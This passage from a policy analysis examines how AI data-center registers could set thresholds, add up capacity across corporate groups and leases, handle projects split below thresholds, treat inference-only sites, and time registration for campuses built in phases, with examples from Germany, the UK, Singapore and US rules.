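The effective gap between the German and EU thresholds is larger than the nominal one. According to IHK's presentation, Bitkom reads the 300 kW as covering all installed equipment, including cooling. With 20% to 50% overhead, that leaves 200 to 250 kW for the computers, at most half the EU figure. "Non-redundant" means that owners don't count supplies twice if they never run at the same time, a rule that also covers standby connections.

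German law comes closest to the double duty described above, giving information duties to both a data center's operator and the companies that operate IT equipment inside it. The landlord's problem remains, because a colocation operator still depends on other companies for some of its data and has no direct influence over whether they provide it. A rule with two duties should therefore hold each party responsible only for what it controls, so that a landlord isn't in violation when a tenant fails to report.

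Requiring more companies to report also does not ensure that they comply. Germany published its data-center register for the first time in August 2026. According to *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, an article critical of the government's policy, the register named only 319 of an estimated 1,000 data centers that had to report, and another 166 reported anonymously. The shortfall is large, although the estimate of 1,000 may be well off because the available counts of German data centers rely on voluntary surveys.

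The German definition may soon change. In *Referentenentwurf Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), Bitkom welcomed a draft that would align the definition with the EU directive. It also asked the government to restore an exemption for network nodes, which mainly connect other data centers and process little data themselves. The Bundestag first debated the resulting bill on September 24 (*Beschleunigte Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie beraten*, 2026). The bill would cut much of the act back to what EU law requires. Observers expected a vote in November.

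The UK's threshold is 1 MW for shared data centers and 10 MW for enterprise data centers, which the UK government's *Data centres* describes as operated solely for the IT needs of the person who owns them. Read strictly, that wording could exclude a retailer's 5 MW data center if a property subsidiary owns it or if the retailer leases the whole building for twenty years. The 1 MW threshold would then apply, although the machines and their use are the same. The EU avoids this problem by considering who manages the data center and whose needs it serves, without mentioning ownership.

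Cloud companies that run their own buildings have a different complaint, because the UK already regulates cloud computing services. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains that a company could face duplicate obligations if its data centers exist only to deliver those services. Microsoft wants the bill to exclude such data centers. That would be reasonable in a law about service outages, since the cloud duties cover the same interruptions, but it would remove many of the most important buildings from an AI register.

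In Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), the British minister Kanishka Narayan acknowledged that capacity is only a proxy for how essential a data center is. He said that the bill's rules on critical suppliers would partly cover important sites below the threshold. An AI register with a similar power to name individual sites could keep a high threshold and still add a small cluster of particular concern.

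The bill was close to passing at the end of November. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24 and that the Lords would consider the Commons' changes on December 7. The data-center duties also need secondary legislation before they take effect.

### Subsidiaries, joint ventures and leased chips

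None of these European thresholds adds a company's sites together across a country. A rule that did could cover much of the market through a few companies. In the UK, ten operators control two-thirds of live data-center capacity, according to the government's paper. But large companies own assets through other companies, so the rule would have to define whose assets count.

Subsidiaries are the simplest case. The rule can add together everything held by companies with the same ultimate parent, meaning the company at the top of the chain of control. Joint ventures are harder because they may have two parents, neither of which controls them. The threshold is 50,500 H100s. Suppose one company has 40,000, another has 25,000, and each owns half of a venture with 30,000 more.

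| Treatment of the venture | First parent | Second parent | Venture | Who registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts in full for each parent | 70,000 | 55,000 | Not counted separately | Both parents |
| Counts in proportion to shares | 55,000 | 40,000 | Not counted separately | First parent |
| Counts only for a parent with control | 40,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 | Nobody |

Under the control test, 95,000 H100s stay off the register. Proportional counting produces a correct national total but leaves out a parent that might be able to use all the venture's machines for one job. Full counting is better for a register, provided the agency subtracts the overlap when it calculates national capacity, because the two parents' totals count the venture's machines twice and add up to 125,000.

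Leases can separate ownership from use. An AI company may prefer to have investors set up a financing vehicle, a company that borrows money, buys the chips and leases them to the AI company. Suppose tenant A owns the 30,000 H100s in the fifth building and leases those in the first two buildings from two unrelated vehicles, one for each building. Counting by legal owner gives three owners with 30,000 H100s each, and none of them registers, although tenant A still runs all 90,000.

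A better rule would attribute chips to whoever has the right to decide what they run for a lasting period, perhaps a year. This is close to EPA's narrow reading of control, which depends on who can dictate particular decisions. Tracing the vehicles to their ultimate parents would lead to investors instead. An insurer with money in many such vehicles could then appear on the register as one of the country's largest holders of computing power without being able to run any jobs. The legal owner should still appear in the register entry, because its purchase records are the best check on the number of chips.

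Singapore can cover large businesses without tracing hardware. The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* describes a licensing law, passed on October 7, 2026, that applies at 10 MW of electrical capacity or at S$100 million in average annual revenue from users in Singapore. Revenue comes from a company's accounts, so nobody has to decide where a site ends to apply the revenue test. That test would work poorly for AI training, because a developer that trains models on its own machines may earn nothing from the models for months.

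### The AI Diffusion Rule

The best example of adding up chips across sites is the AI Diffusion Rule, an export-control rule that BIS issued in January 2025 and has since withdrawn. It set limits for whole countries and companies, regardless of which buildings held the chips.

For most countries, the rule presumed approval of chip exports up to a total of 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, according to National Law Review. That is about 50,000 H100s, with a combined 8-bit peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. A country's three-year allocation was therefore almost exactly enough for one cluster at the 2023 executive order's threshold.

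Companies could get more through special authorizations. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that a trusted company from a closely allied country could deploy up to 7% of its global AI processing capacity in various other countries. A company from a middle group of countries could buy the equivalent of 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years. If those were H100s, their combined peak would be 6.3 × 10²⁰ operations per second, however many sites the company divided them among.

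BIS could check the 320,000 limit by adding up export records, but to apply the 7% limit it also had to know how many accelerators the company had worldwide. A company with a million H100-equivalents could place 70,000 under the 7% limit, and one with 200,000 could place 14,000. A percentage is therefore a poor choice for a register, because applying it requires already having the totals that the register is meant to collect.

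Under the rule, BIS would also presume denial of a license if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, regardless of the applicant's own location. Similarly, BIS guidance told companies that rent out computing to treat it as a warning sign if they would be helping to train certain advanced models for a customer with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a destination of concern.

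The ultimate-parent test excluded recipients whose parent was from a prohibited country, but it did not add up the chips that one parent's subsidiaries received. As Mondaq describes it, the exception for small shipments allowed a set amount per calendar year to each "ultimate consignee", the final recipient. On that wording, ten sister companies could each have received 1,700 H100s a year, or 17,000 together, unless another provision stopped them. A register would need to apply its threshold to the combined 17,000.

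Because BIS withdrew the rule, there is little evidence of how well it could have traced corporate groups. Tracing them would also be harder for a domestic register than for BIS. BIS can see exports because they need a license or an exception, whereas a company buying chips at home needs neither. Companies also had a reason to disclose their holdings to BIS, since disclosure could win them permission to export. A foreign parent gains nothing by reporting its data centers in Asia to a US register. A realistic reporting duty would cover what any group owns or controls within the country, and worldwide holdings only for groups headquartered there.

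### Matching the method to the purpose

| Purpose | Add up by | Measure | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the grid stable | Location, across all its connection points | Connected load | Site operator |
| Protecting services that share a building | Location, with a lower threshold for shared sites | IT load | Site operator |
| Finding clusters that can train large models | Network, presuming that neighboring buildings with fiber between them are joined | Peak OP/s | Whoever runs the accelerators, with the landlord naming its tenants |
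| Finding companies with a large total capacity | Corporate group, including leased and reserved chips | Peak OP/s | The group, with cloud companies naming large customers |

An AI regulator has good reason to use both of the last two methods, keeping a separate total for each. The six tenants with 20,000 H100s each would appear only if a network joined them or they couldn't show that their machines were separate. A company with 60 small sites would appear only in the corporate total. On the example campus at 8-bit precision, the four neighboring buildings would be registered under the network total, and the fifth would be added under tenant A's corporate total.

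The corporate total is much harder to check. Utility records and a site visit can show that a campus is missing from the register, but they wouldn't reveal that a company had left a subsidiary or lease out of its declaration. To find those omissions, the agency would have to compare declarations with chip makers' sales records. A small agency could reasonably begin with campuses and add the corporate total once it has access to those records. Until then, a company with many medium-sized sites could stay off the register without concealing any of them.

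## Dividing a facility into parts below the threshold

A company that wants 60 MW of capacity can stay under a 50 MW threshold by building two 30 MW data centers, if the rule counts each one separately. An owner who expands from 49 MW to 51 MW goes from having no duty to having the full duty, and so takes on the entire cost of complying by adding 2 MW.

Few companies would divide a project only to avoid registering it, because registering is cheap and dividing a project is expensive. More would do so to avoid inspections, bad publicity or the need for a license.

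### Evidence that companies stay just below thresholds

Until the end of 2025, English solar developers had a strong reason to keep projects at or below 50 MW, because larger ones needed approval from the national government instead of the local council. An industry representative in PV Tech's *Nationally significant infrastructure projects* estimated that local approval took less than a year and national approval up to four or five years. A planning lawyer said in pv magazine's *UK planning reform targets solar development dead zone* (2024) that projects of up to 100 MW had "arguably fallen in the planning dead zone".

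In 2022, Newark and Sherwood District Council received applications for two 49.9 MW solar farms on adjoining land. The applicants were different companies, but they had the same address, agent and landowner. The council had accepted the applications separately and was unsure whether it should have, according to the Planning Inspectorate's *Advice to Newark and Sherwood District Council* (2022).

Other developers stayed below 50 MW by choosing how to measure capacity. TLT's *High Court reviews policy on sub 50MW overplanted solar farms* describes a project with 78.54 MW of panels whose output to the grid would not exceed 49.9 MW. Developers ordinarily install extra panels because panels rarely produce their full rated power, but here measuring output to the grid also kept the project on the local side of the threshold. In another enquiry to the Planning Inspectorate, someone doubted the 49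 MW claimed for a farm with 205,656 panels. The panels would have to average less than 243 watts each to total under 50 MW, which is low for panels of 1.66 square meters.

These cases suggest that some developers designed to the threshold, but anecdotes don't show how common this was. The government raised the threshold to 100 MW on December 31, 2025, according to Solar Power Portal's *Infrastructure Planning Order puts legislation in place for higher solar NSIP threshold* (2025). If applications now shift from 49.9 MW toward 99.9 MW, that will be much better evidence that developers design to the threshold.

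The clearest data-center example involves air-pollution permits. Project Jupiter is a campus under construction in New Mexico that will supply computing to OpenAI. In 2025, a company affiliated with its developer applied for permits for two gas-fired power plants with a total of 41 turbines. The plants would emit 248.9 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Project Jupiter permit applications forecast massive carbon fuel use*. Each plant was just under the 250-ton threshold for a major permit, but together they would emit almost twice that amount. Colin Cox, an environmental lawyer, told KANW (2025) that the developers had split the project to avoid monitoring its effects on air quality.

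The developer said there were two power plants because the data-center buildings had to be close together and the remaining land had room for plants in two places about 1.25 miles apart. New Mexico's air regulator treated the plants as separate sources because their parcels didn't touch, although both would power the same campus. The land may well explain why there were two plants, but it doesn't explain why each plant's emissions came within about a ton of the threshold. That closeness suggests that someone had calculated the emissions with the threshold in mind.

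News From The States reports that the developers later replaced both plants with fuel cells. A draft analysis in the New Mexico Environment Department's *Statement of Basis* (2026) puts the new plant's emissions below 250 tons for every regulated pollutant, so it would avoid the major permit without being divided.

No published study appears to have tested whether data centers cluster just below a power threshold. A US study would be early, because Texas's 75 MW threshold is the only US threshold discussed here that was in force by late 2026. The records are also poor, since Epoch AI's database misses many sites below 100 MW, and a register that lists only facilities above its threshold can't be used to find a cluster below it.

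### How existing laws deal with division

Companies have many ordinary reasons to divide a data center into separate projects. A utility may have 40 MW available at each of two substations but not 80 MW at either, and lenders may want a separate company to own each building so that they can seize it if the borrower defaults. A division made to stay below the threshold can look identical from outside, and existing laws differ mainly in whether the company's motive matters.

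Motive is not a factor in EPA's test for a single source. EPA also has a separate policy, called project aggregation, for companies that expand an existing major source in steps. An expansion can need a major permit only if it raises emissions by a significant amount, which for nitrogen oxides is 40 tons a year. Two expansions that each add 30 tons a year of nitrogen oxides would both avoid the permit requirement if regulators assessed them separately.

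Under EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018), regulators combine expansions that are "substantially related" technically or economically. Signs include joint planning, connected equipment, and one expansion being much less useful without the other. Expansions don't qualify merely because they serve the plant's general purpose or happen at the same time. EPA presumes that expansions three or more years apart are unrelated, counting from the date of each permit, or from the start of construction if there is no permit. Evidence of a single, phased investment plan can overcome this presumption.

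The policy is in force, but it has less weight than a regulation. EPA issued it in January 2009, suspended it within weeks and brought it into effect only in November 2018. States with their own approved programs may keep their own interpretation. EPA's *Final Action Project Aggregation*, a web page last updated in January 2026, still presents the policy as current. National Law Review reports that EPA's page for data center developers includes guidance on combining projects.

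EPA has twice failed to turn the policy into a regulation. It gave up the first time because it couldn't draw a clear line between related and unrelated changes. It withdrew a second proposal in July 2025. The withdrawal notice, *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2025), explains that regulators might interpret undefined terms such as "substantially related" and "economic viability" differently. EPA also accepted that it had identified no past permits in which regulators combined too much or too little. That is only weak evidence that improper division is rare, because the notice doesn't describe any systematic search for cases.

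Air law also lets an owner stay below a threshold openly by accepting an enforceable limit. Gibson Dunn quotes EPA guidance that calls this a legal way to avoid the operating-permit program for major sources. The backup generators at the example campus's four neighboring buildings could emit 400 tons in 500 hours. If the owner accepted a limit of 300 hours a year, the generators' potential emissions would fall to 240 tons, below the threshold for a major construction permit. S&P Global reports that data centers often rely on minor permits for backup generators and other power sources.

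Equipment can still exceed an accepted limit, so someone has to check the hours. Under federal rules, a source that becomes major because regulators relax its limit has to meet the major-permit requirements as if construction had not begun, which deters owners from accepting a limit only until construction is over. For computing, a limit on installed accelerators would be easier to check than one on hours of use. But accepted limits make little sense as a way to avoid registration itself, since an agency that monitors a site's limit already knows more about the site than a register would contain. They are more useful for avoiding heavier duties that might follow registration.

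Under US law, whether splitting a cash transaction is a crime depends on motive. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it illegal to cause a bank not to file a report "for the purpose of evading" the requirement. Someone who divides $27,000 into three deposits for that purpose commits a crime even if the money is legitimate. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*.

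Intent is difficult to prove. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a gambler who had bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each at different banks to pay a casino debt, because the jury had not been required to find that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed the requirement to prove such knowledge later the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that the purpose was to evade a report. Intent would be harder to prove for a data center, because there are far more innocent reasons for building two 30 MW halls than for making three $9,000 deposits in a week.

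The EU's Court of Justice has judged divided projects by their combined effects. EU law requires an environmental assessment of projects likely to have significant effects on the environment, and governments may use size thresholds to decide which projects those are. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the court ruled against thresholds that exempted certain activities, including peat extraction on less than 50 hectares, without considering cumulative effects. It held that developers must not be able to escape assessment by splitting up a project whose parts would together have significant effects. In *Commission v Spain* (2004), the court ruled that Spain should have assessed a 13 km section of a 251 km railway line, because authorities could otherwise exempt any long railway by dividing it into short sections.

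Neither ruling required proof that anyone meant to evade the law. But the court left governments to work out how to count small projects together, and someone still has to predict their combined effect. A computing rule could instead use combined capacity, which is easier to calculate, but it would still need a test for which sites to combine.

### Four designs for computing

Suppose a rule applies a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second at 8-bit precision to each building separately. All five buildings in the example are exempt, because each has a capacity of 5.9 × 10¹⁹. As before, tenant A owns the accelerators in the first, second and fifth buildings, and tenant B owns those in the third and fourth. The fifth building is 10 km away. The table compares four safeguards that a drafter could add.

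| Safeguard | What the regulator must prove | What an honest operator must track | Four neighboring buildings | Fifth building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent test | Somebody divided the facility to avoid registering | Its reasons for the layout | Exempt without evidence of motive | Exempt without evidence of motive |
| Relatedness test | Listed facts, such as a shared substation or training network | Shared equipment and network links | Register if a listed fact joins them | Exempt unless a training network joins it |
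| Owner-wide total | Who controls the accelerators, and how many there are | Accelerators across all sites, subsidiaries and leases | Register | Register |
| Short notice above 10¹⁹ | One building's capacity | Each building's capacity | Send short notices | Send a short notice |

An intent test burdens honest companies least, because they need only keep planning documents they would probably keep anyway. But the agency has to know about the buildings before it can investigate why they are separate, so the test does little to help it find unknown facilities. On the example campus, the agency would need something like an email or an early drawing of one large hall to prove intent. A ban on deliberate division is more useful for punishing the worst cases than for deciding who must register.

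A relatedness test avoids the question of motive. EPA's difficulties suggest that the rule should list physical facts instead of using a phrase like "substantially related". For example, the four neighboring buildings would count together if they shared a substation, even though two tenants use them. An owner could give each building its own substation, but that costs money, and a training network between the buildings would still make them count together. EPA's broader signs of relatedness could include the fifth building if one investment plan covered all five. A list of physical facts would exclude it unless a training network connected it to the others, and tenant A could still use it for training that needs little communication between buildings.

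A three-year presumption would add little here. The neighboring buildings open over eighteen months, so the presumption wouldn't separate them if their approvals followed the same schedule. It could separate the fifth building if its approval came much later, but a building's age doesn't affect whether its accelerators can work with those in other buildings.

With an owner-wide total, both tenants exceed the threshold, so all five buildings must register regardless of their layout or network. Air law doesn't use an owner-wide total. CleanTechnica's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026) cites a Sierra Club finding that Amazon's minor permits in Northern Virginia allow its backup generators to emit 4,200 tons of nitrogen oxides, about 17 times the 250-ton threshold. The figure comes from a campaign group and doesn't show that Amazon divided any facility, because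 a company with many sites will have many permits.

The solar applications in Newark and Sherwood show how adding up capacity by owner can fail. A company can put each site in a different subsidiary, and the agency then has to prove who controls them. A rule could presume common control when companies share an address and an agent, unless they show otherwise. Unrelated firms that use the same corporate-services office would then have to show that they are separate, though a short explanation should be enough.

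The lower tier requires the least proof. A company with 150,000 H100s could avoid a 10²⁰ threshold with three sites of 50,000 each. To avoid sending notices at 10¹⁹ as well, it would need 30 sites of 5,000 each. Some owners might now stay just below 10¹⁹, but that would save them only a page of paperwork. However, the lower tier gives the agency a longer list to manage, including many sites that have nothing to do with large training runs.

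Minor air permits already work somewhat like this. Critics could add up Project Jupiter's two plants because both required applications, and the English council noticed the adjoining solar farms for the same reason. But somebody has to see the filings together, and S&P Global reports that commenters on both sides of an EPA proposal described public notice of minor permits as inconsistent between states. A computing register would work better if every notice went to one agency and named both the building's owner and the company controlling the accelerators.

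The lower tier also makes a relatedness test easier to apply. The agency would receive five notices listing the same landlord and nearly identical capacities, four of them from neighboring addresses. It could then ask for network diagrams and the substation's records before deciding whether the buildings need full registration. The fifth notice would list tenant A, giving the agency a reason to ask whether that building runs jobs with the first two.

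## Whether facilities that mainly run models should be exempt

Tenant A might answer that the fifth building is used only for inference, which means running finished models for users. Training changes a model's parameters, while inference uses them unchanged to produce output such as an answer or code. If a register exists to find the places where companies make new models, a building used only for inference arguably doesn't belong on it. But the building may contain the same chips as a training cluster, so a drafter has to decide whether a facility's current use matters or only what its machines could do.

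### What "for AI training" means

The phrase "for AI training" in the 2024 version of the US cluster definition most naturally describes what the hardware can do, so a cluster that has only run a chatbot would meet the definition. If the phrase described how the hardware is used, the same cluster would be exempt. BIS's explanation in the Federal Register supports the first reading, since BIS wanted information from companies that "have the computing hardware necessary to develop" powerful models.

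Even the use reading might have exempted few clusters, because BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. That includes fine-tuning, which adjusts a model after its main training. BIS gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model based on people's judgments of its answers. The definition set no minimum, so a cluster that served users all year and fine-tuned a model for one weekend would have counted as used for training.

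The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14141* (2025), on building data centers on federal land, defined a "frontier AI data center" as one "capable of being used to develop, within a reasonable time frame" a model that roughly matched the state of the art. A site also had to be used mainly for developing or operating AI, so one that only ran models could qualify if it was powerful enough. The phrase "reasonable time frame" is vague. At 40% utilization, a cluster with a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second would need about 145 days for a training run the size of Grok 4's, so it would qualify under a five-month limit but not a three-month one.

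President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 through the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The new order defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load "dedicated to AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation". (Synthetic data is artificially generated, often by a model, and developers can use it for training.) The four uses count together toward the threshold, so a project with 60 MW for inference and 50 MW for training qualifies.

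If the example campus counts as one facility, its four neighboring buildings have a combined connected load of 144 to 180 MW, which meets the threshold whatever the tenants do. If only training counted and tenant B did only inference, the total would be tenant A's 72 to 90 MW, and the campus would fall below the threshold.

Developers have a reason to meet this definition because the order offers qualifying projects faster permits, financial support and access to federal land. Under a registration rule, some owners would try to fall outside the definition, perhaps by arguing that a hall isn't "dedicated" to AI if it also does ordinary computing. Relabeling training as inference wouldn't help them, though.

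### The case for an exemption

An exemption would shorten the register. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, counting research, training and inference together. The five best-funded developers combined probably used less than half. Some of the rest presumably runs models that other companies made, although the estimate doesn't show how much. Maksimov cites a McKinsey projection that inference may account for over half of all AI computing by 2030, but cautions that companies publish too little data to assess this accurately. If the projection is right, an agency looking for training clusters would have to sort through a growing number of entries without an exemption.

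Some inference hardware is also poorly suited to training. Running a model takes much less memory than training it and can often use 4-bit numbers, while training usually needs more precision. Different users' requests are independent, so the servers handling them need no fast network between them. A chip designed only for inference can therefore leave out much of what training requires. A site full of such chips might have a very high rated capacity at 4-bit precision and still be almost useless for training a large model.

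This is a good reason to exempt hardware that is unsuitable for training, but not to exempt a site with ordinary accelerators just because its owner currently uses them mainly to run models.

### How developers divide their computing

Company accounts are the best public evidence of how much computing goes to inference. Anthropic disclosed its spending in a 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks it down. Epoch AI took figures for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai from their listing documents.

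| Company and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving users | Share for serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.20 billion | $1.14 billion | 49% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $5.93 billion | $3.02 billion | 34% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

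Anthropic's shares for serving users are upper limits because they include the highest plausible cost of free access. Anthropic said that demand exceeded its available computing capacity, so the decline doesn't mean that customers lost interest. The amount it spent on serving users partly reflects how much capacity it could get.

However, these accounts don't divide computing into training and inference. Some research spending goes to inference, such as Anthropic staff's use of the company's model, Claude, and the generation of synthetic data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the runs that produced released models took only 9.6% of research computing spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The estimates have wide margins of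 error and measure spending rather than operations. Even so, a rule that counted only final runs as training would probably exempt most of the computing that developers use to create new models.

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction even harder to draw, because generating the answers that the model learns from is technically inference. By the usual estimate, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If the model learns from every token it generates, about a quarter of the arithmetic is inference.

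Inference takes a larger share of the chips' time than of the computation because, as Denain and Wu note, chips achieve less of their peak speed when generating output than when training. If they achieved a fifth as much, the same chips would need 10 hours of generation for every 6 hours of learning, so generation would take 63% of the total time. Discarding some answers before the learning step would raise that share.

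A developer can also generate answers and train a model on them in different places, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-2. The owner of a large site that only generated answers could then claim that it never trains anything. BIS's broad definition of training probably covers the whole process, but it doesn't clearly cover a site that only supplies the answers. An exemption should therefore cover only output for users, and output meant for training a model should count as part of training.

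### Switching between uses

Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware. The pool includes Nvidia and AMD GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, a secondhand account of the filing, adds that Anthropic built its own software to distribute work across these chips. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it allocates computing among training, research and customers.

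A company with such a pool can largely choose which sites an exemption covers. If ten equal sites each spend 34% of their time serving users, none of them mainly runs models. If the company shifts that work so that three sites only serve users, those three become exempt, although its total training capacity hasn't changed.

A site's user can change as well. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX built data centers for its own AI work and now rents part of that capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google. SpaceX or Anthropic can end their agreement on 90 days' notice once the initial periods finish in January and March 2027. A declaration by SpaceX about its own use would become wrong once a tenant with different plans moved in.

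How quickly a site can switch from running models to training them depends mostly on its network. If the accelerators already have fast connections to each other, the operator only has to load different software, which could take days or less. If the owner built the site to handle separate user requests, ordinary training across the whole site might require new switches and cables. The evidence from Anthropic shows that a large developer runs its chips as a common pool, but not how often any particular site switches between the two uses.

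Even a brief switch from running models to training them could matter. A cluster at the 10²⁰ threshold could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month, so an owner that declared the cluster's use once a quarter could start and finish a run between declarations.

### Large deployments

Some governments may want to know about large inference sites even if nobody trains a model there. One copy of a model with 500 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a server with eight H100s. If the accelerators on the example campus were all H100s, the four neighboring buildings could run 15,000 copies, and each copy could handle many requests at once.

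The work such sites can do is growing faster than their rated speed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out multi-step tasks, grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for model output appears to be growing much faster than supply, which gives companies a reason to keep building these sites.

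Theft is also a risk at inference sites, because running a model requires keeping its parameters on the machines, and a thief who copied them could run the model elsewhere. BIS's 2024 proposal included questions about who possessed a powerful model's parameters and how they protected them. Exempting inference sites would leave many of the buildings that hold those parameters unregistered.

A list of buildings contains little information about how people use the models inside them. Developers and cloud companies are usually better sources of information about misuse than the buildings' owners. The argument for registering large deployments is therefore strongest when the government wants to protect the sites or find them in an emergency.

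### Three possible rules

Suppose tenant A trains models in the first two buildings of the example campus, while tenant B uses identical H100s in the third and fourth to run models for customers. As before, a fast network joins each tenant's pair of buildings, so both tenants exceed a threshold of 10²⁰ at 8 bits. Tenant A has to register under any of the rules below.

| Rule | Must tenant B register? | How an agency can check | Main weakness |
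|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Yes | Chip inventory and purchase records | Lists sites that may never train a model |
| Exemption by hardware design | Yes, because H100s can train models | The same, with tests of unfamiliar chips | Exempt chips can still generate answers for reinforcement learning |
| Exemption by declared use, with notice of change | No, until it plans to train | Job logs, power readings, network traffic and visits | The operator can switch without giving notice |

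A rule with no exemption is the easiest to check, since the agency needs to know only which chips are there. It adds some unnecessary entries to the list, but this is a minor drawback if facilities only have to register. The agency can ask registrants how they use their chips if it wants to sort them.

For a hardware exemption, the agency would have to decide which chips can't reasonably train large models. A yes-or-no list would cause disputes, because training uses the same kind of arithmetic as inference and most inference chips could do some training, though slowly. Chip names are also a poor guide, since Trainium, despite its name, is part of the pool Anthropic shares between training and inference.

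A better method is to rate each chip by its speed at the fastest precision it can use for training. Suppose an inference chip performs 10¹⁶ operations per second at 4 bits but can train only at 16 bits, where it performs 10¹⁵. A site with 50,000 of these chips has a peak of 5 × 10²⁰ by the 4-bit rating and 5 × 10¹⁹ by the training rating. The training rating puts the site below the threshold. The rule then needs no separate exemption, and "for AI training" has a measurable meaning.

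The agency should be more cautious about exempting sites with slow networks, because operators can add cables later or use low-communication training.

An exemption based on declared use would need the most supervision. The rule would have to define "mainly", for example as 90% of accelerator-hours each month spent on output for users, and put the duty on the company that controls the jobs. Job logs would show directly how those hours were divided, but the operator controls the logs.

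Electricity use can partly check a facility's claim that it mainly runs models. According to Maksimov, power use swings suddenly during training, while inference draws lower, steadier power that rises and falls with users' activity over the day. Maksimov wants Congress to make data centers report electricity use for the two separately. If a site claims to serve local customers but runs at full power all night, that would be a reason to ask why. There might be an innocent explanation, since a site with customers on several continents may have no quiet hours, and a company short of capacity may keep every chip busy. Reinforcement learning, a form of training, could also resemble inference while the machines generate answers.

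Network traffic can give the agency another clue about whether a site mainly runs models for users, because such a site has to receive requests from outside and send back answers. But a site that generates answers for training models elsewhere also sends out data, so an inspector might still need to check which jobs the site is running.

To check an exempt site this way, the agency would need to know its location, operator and capacity, along with details of its work that a register wouldn't contain. Exempting the site from registration would therefore save little. Declared use is better suited to deciding whether a registered site should face further requirements, such as inspections. If a government did make registration depend on declared use, it should require operators to give notice before they start training, because a quarterly report could arrive after a month-long run had finished.

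## When a facility built in phases must register

Large AI campuses usually open one building at a time, so a site can run for months below a threshold that its owner always planned to cross. A registration rule therefore has to specify which event triggers the duty to register. Choosing an early event gives the agency time to prepare, but the registry will then include projects that may never open. If the rule waits for a later event, the figures will be accurate, but the machines may already be training a model by then.

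### Six possible starting points

| Starting point | What the owner knows by then | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Land purchase or permit application | Address, developer, rough size | Power, money and tenants may not follow |
| Grid request | Megawatts wanted, and when | The request may be speculative |
| Chip order | Chip models, numbers and buyer | The buyer may install the chips elsewhere |
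| Start of construction | Layout and size of the first buildings | Later buildings may be late or canceled |
| First power | Working electrical supply | Racks may still be empty |
| Crossing the threshold | Installed chips | Little, but the agency gets no warning |

Nobody appears to have published how often permit applications, grid requests or chip orders fail to lead to a built facility. Grid operators evidently think weak requests are common enough to be worth discouraging. Holland & Knight find that six of them have proposed large-load rules that use upfront deposits and readiness requirements, among other tools.

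Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* (2026) reports that SynMax, an analytics company, saw signs of possible delay at 40% of AI data centers under construction. The companies involved deny it, and delayed buildings may still be completed. One of SynMax's examples is a ten-building campus in Shackelford County, Texas, where satellite images from early April 2026 showed six cleared plots and development on only one. In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* still recorded no computers running there, although the site was projected to have 1,400 MW of IT power. A register of planned capacity would have ranked the site far above the campus at Abilene, which had 412 MW in operation.

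A planned expansion can also continue with a different company. OpenAI had intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but moved the extra capacity to other locations, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*. Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe, Abilene's developer, on the adjacent 900 MW site. An entry based on the first plan would have named the wrong company for a data center that may well be built. Early registration rules should therefore require companies to report a change of user as well as a cancellation.

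An agency can also require someone other than the owner to report. FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that PJM was due to launch its Large Load Registry on October 12, 2026, for which utilities would report customers that use large amounts of electricity at a single site.

### Abilene's record

Abilene has an unusually detailed public history. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which combines satellite images with filings and company statements, gives the operating dates and capacities below. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* gives the start of vertical construction, and Baxtel's directory entry *OpenAI* gives the announcement date.

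| Date | Event | IT power in operation | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Land clearing for the first two buildings | 0 | 0 |
| September 2024 | Vertical construction begins | 0 | 0 |
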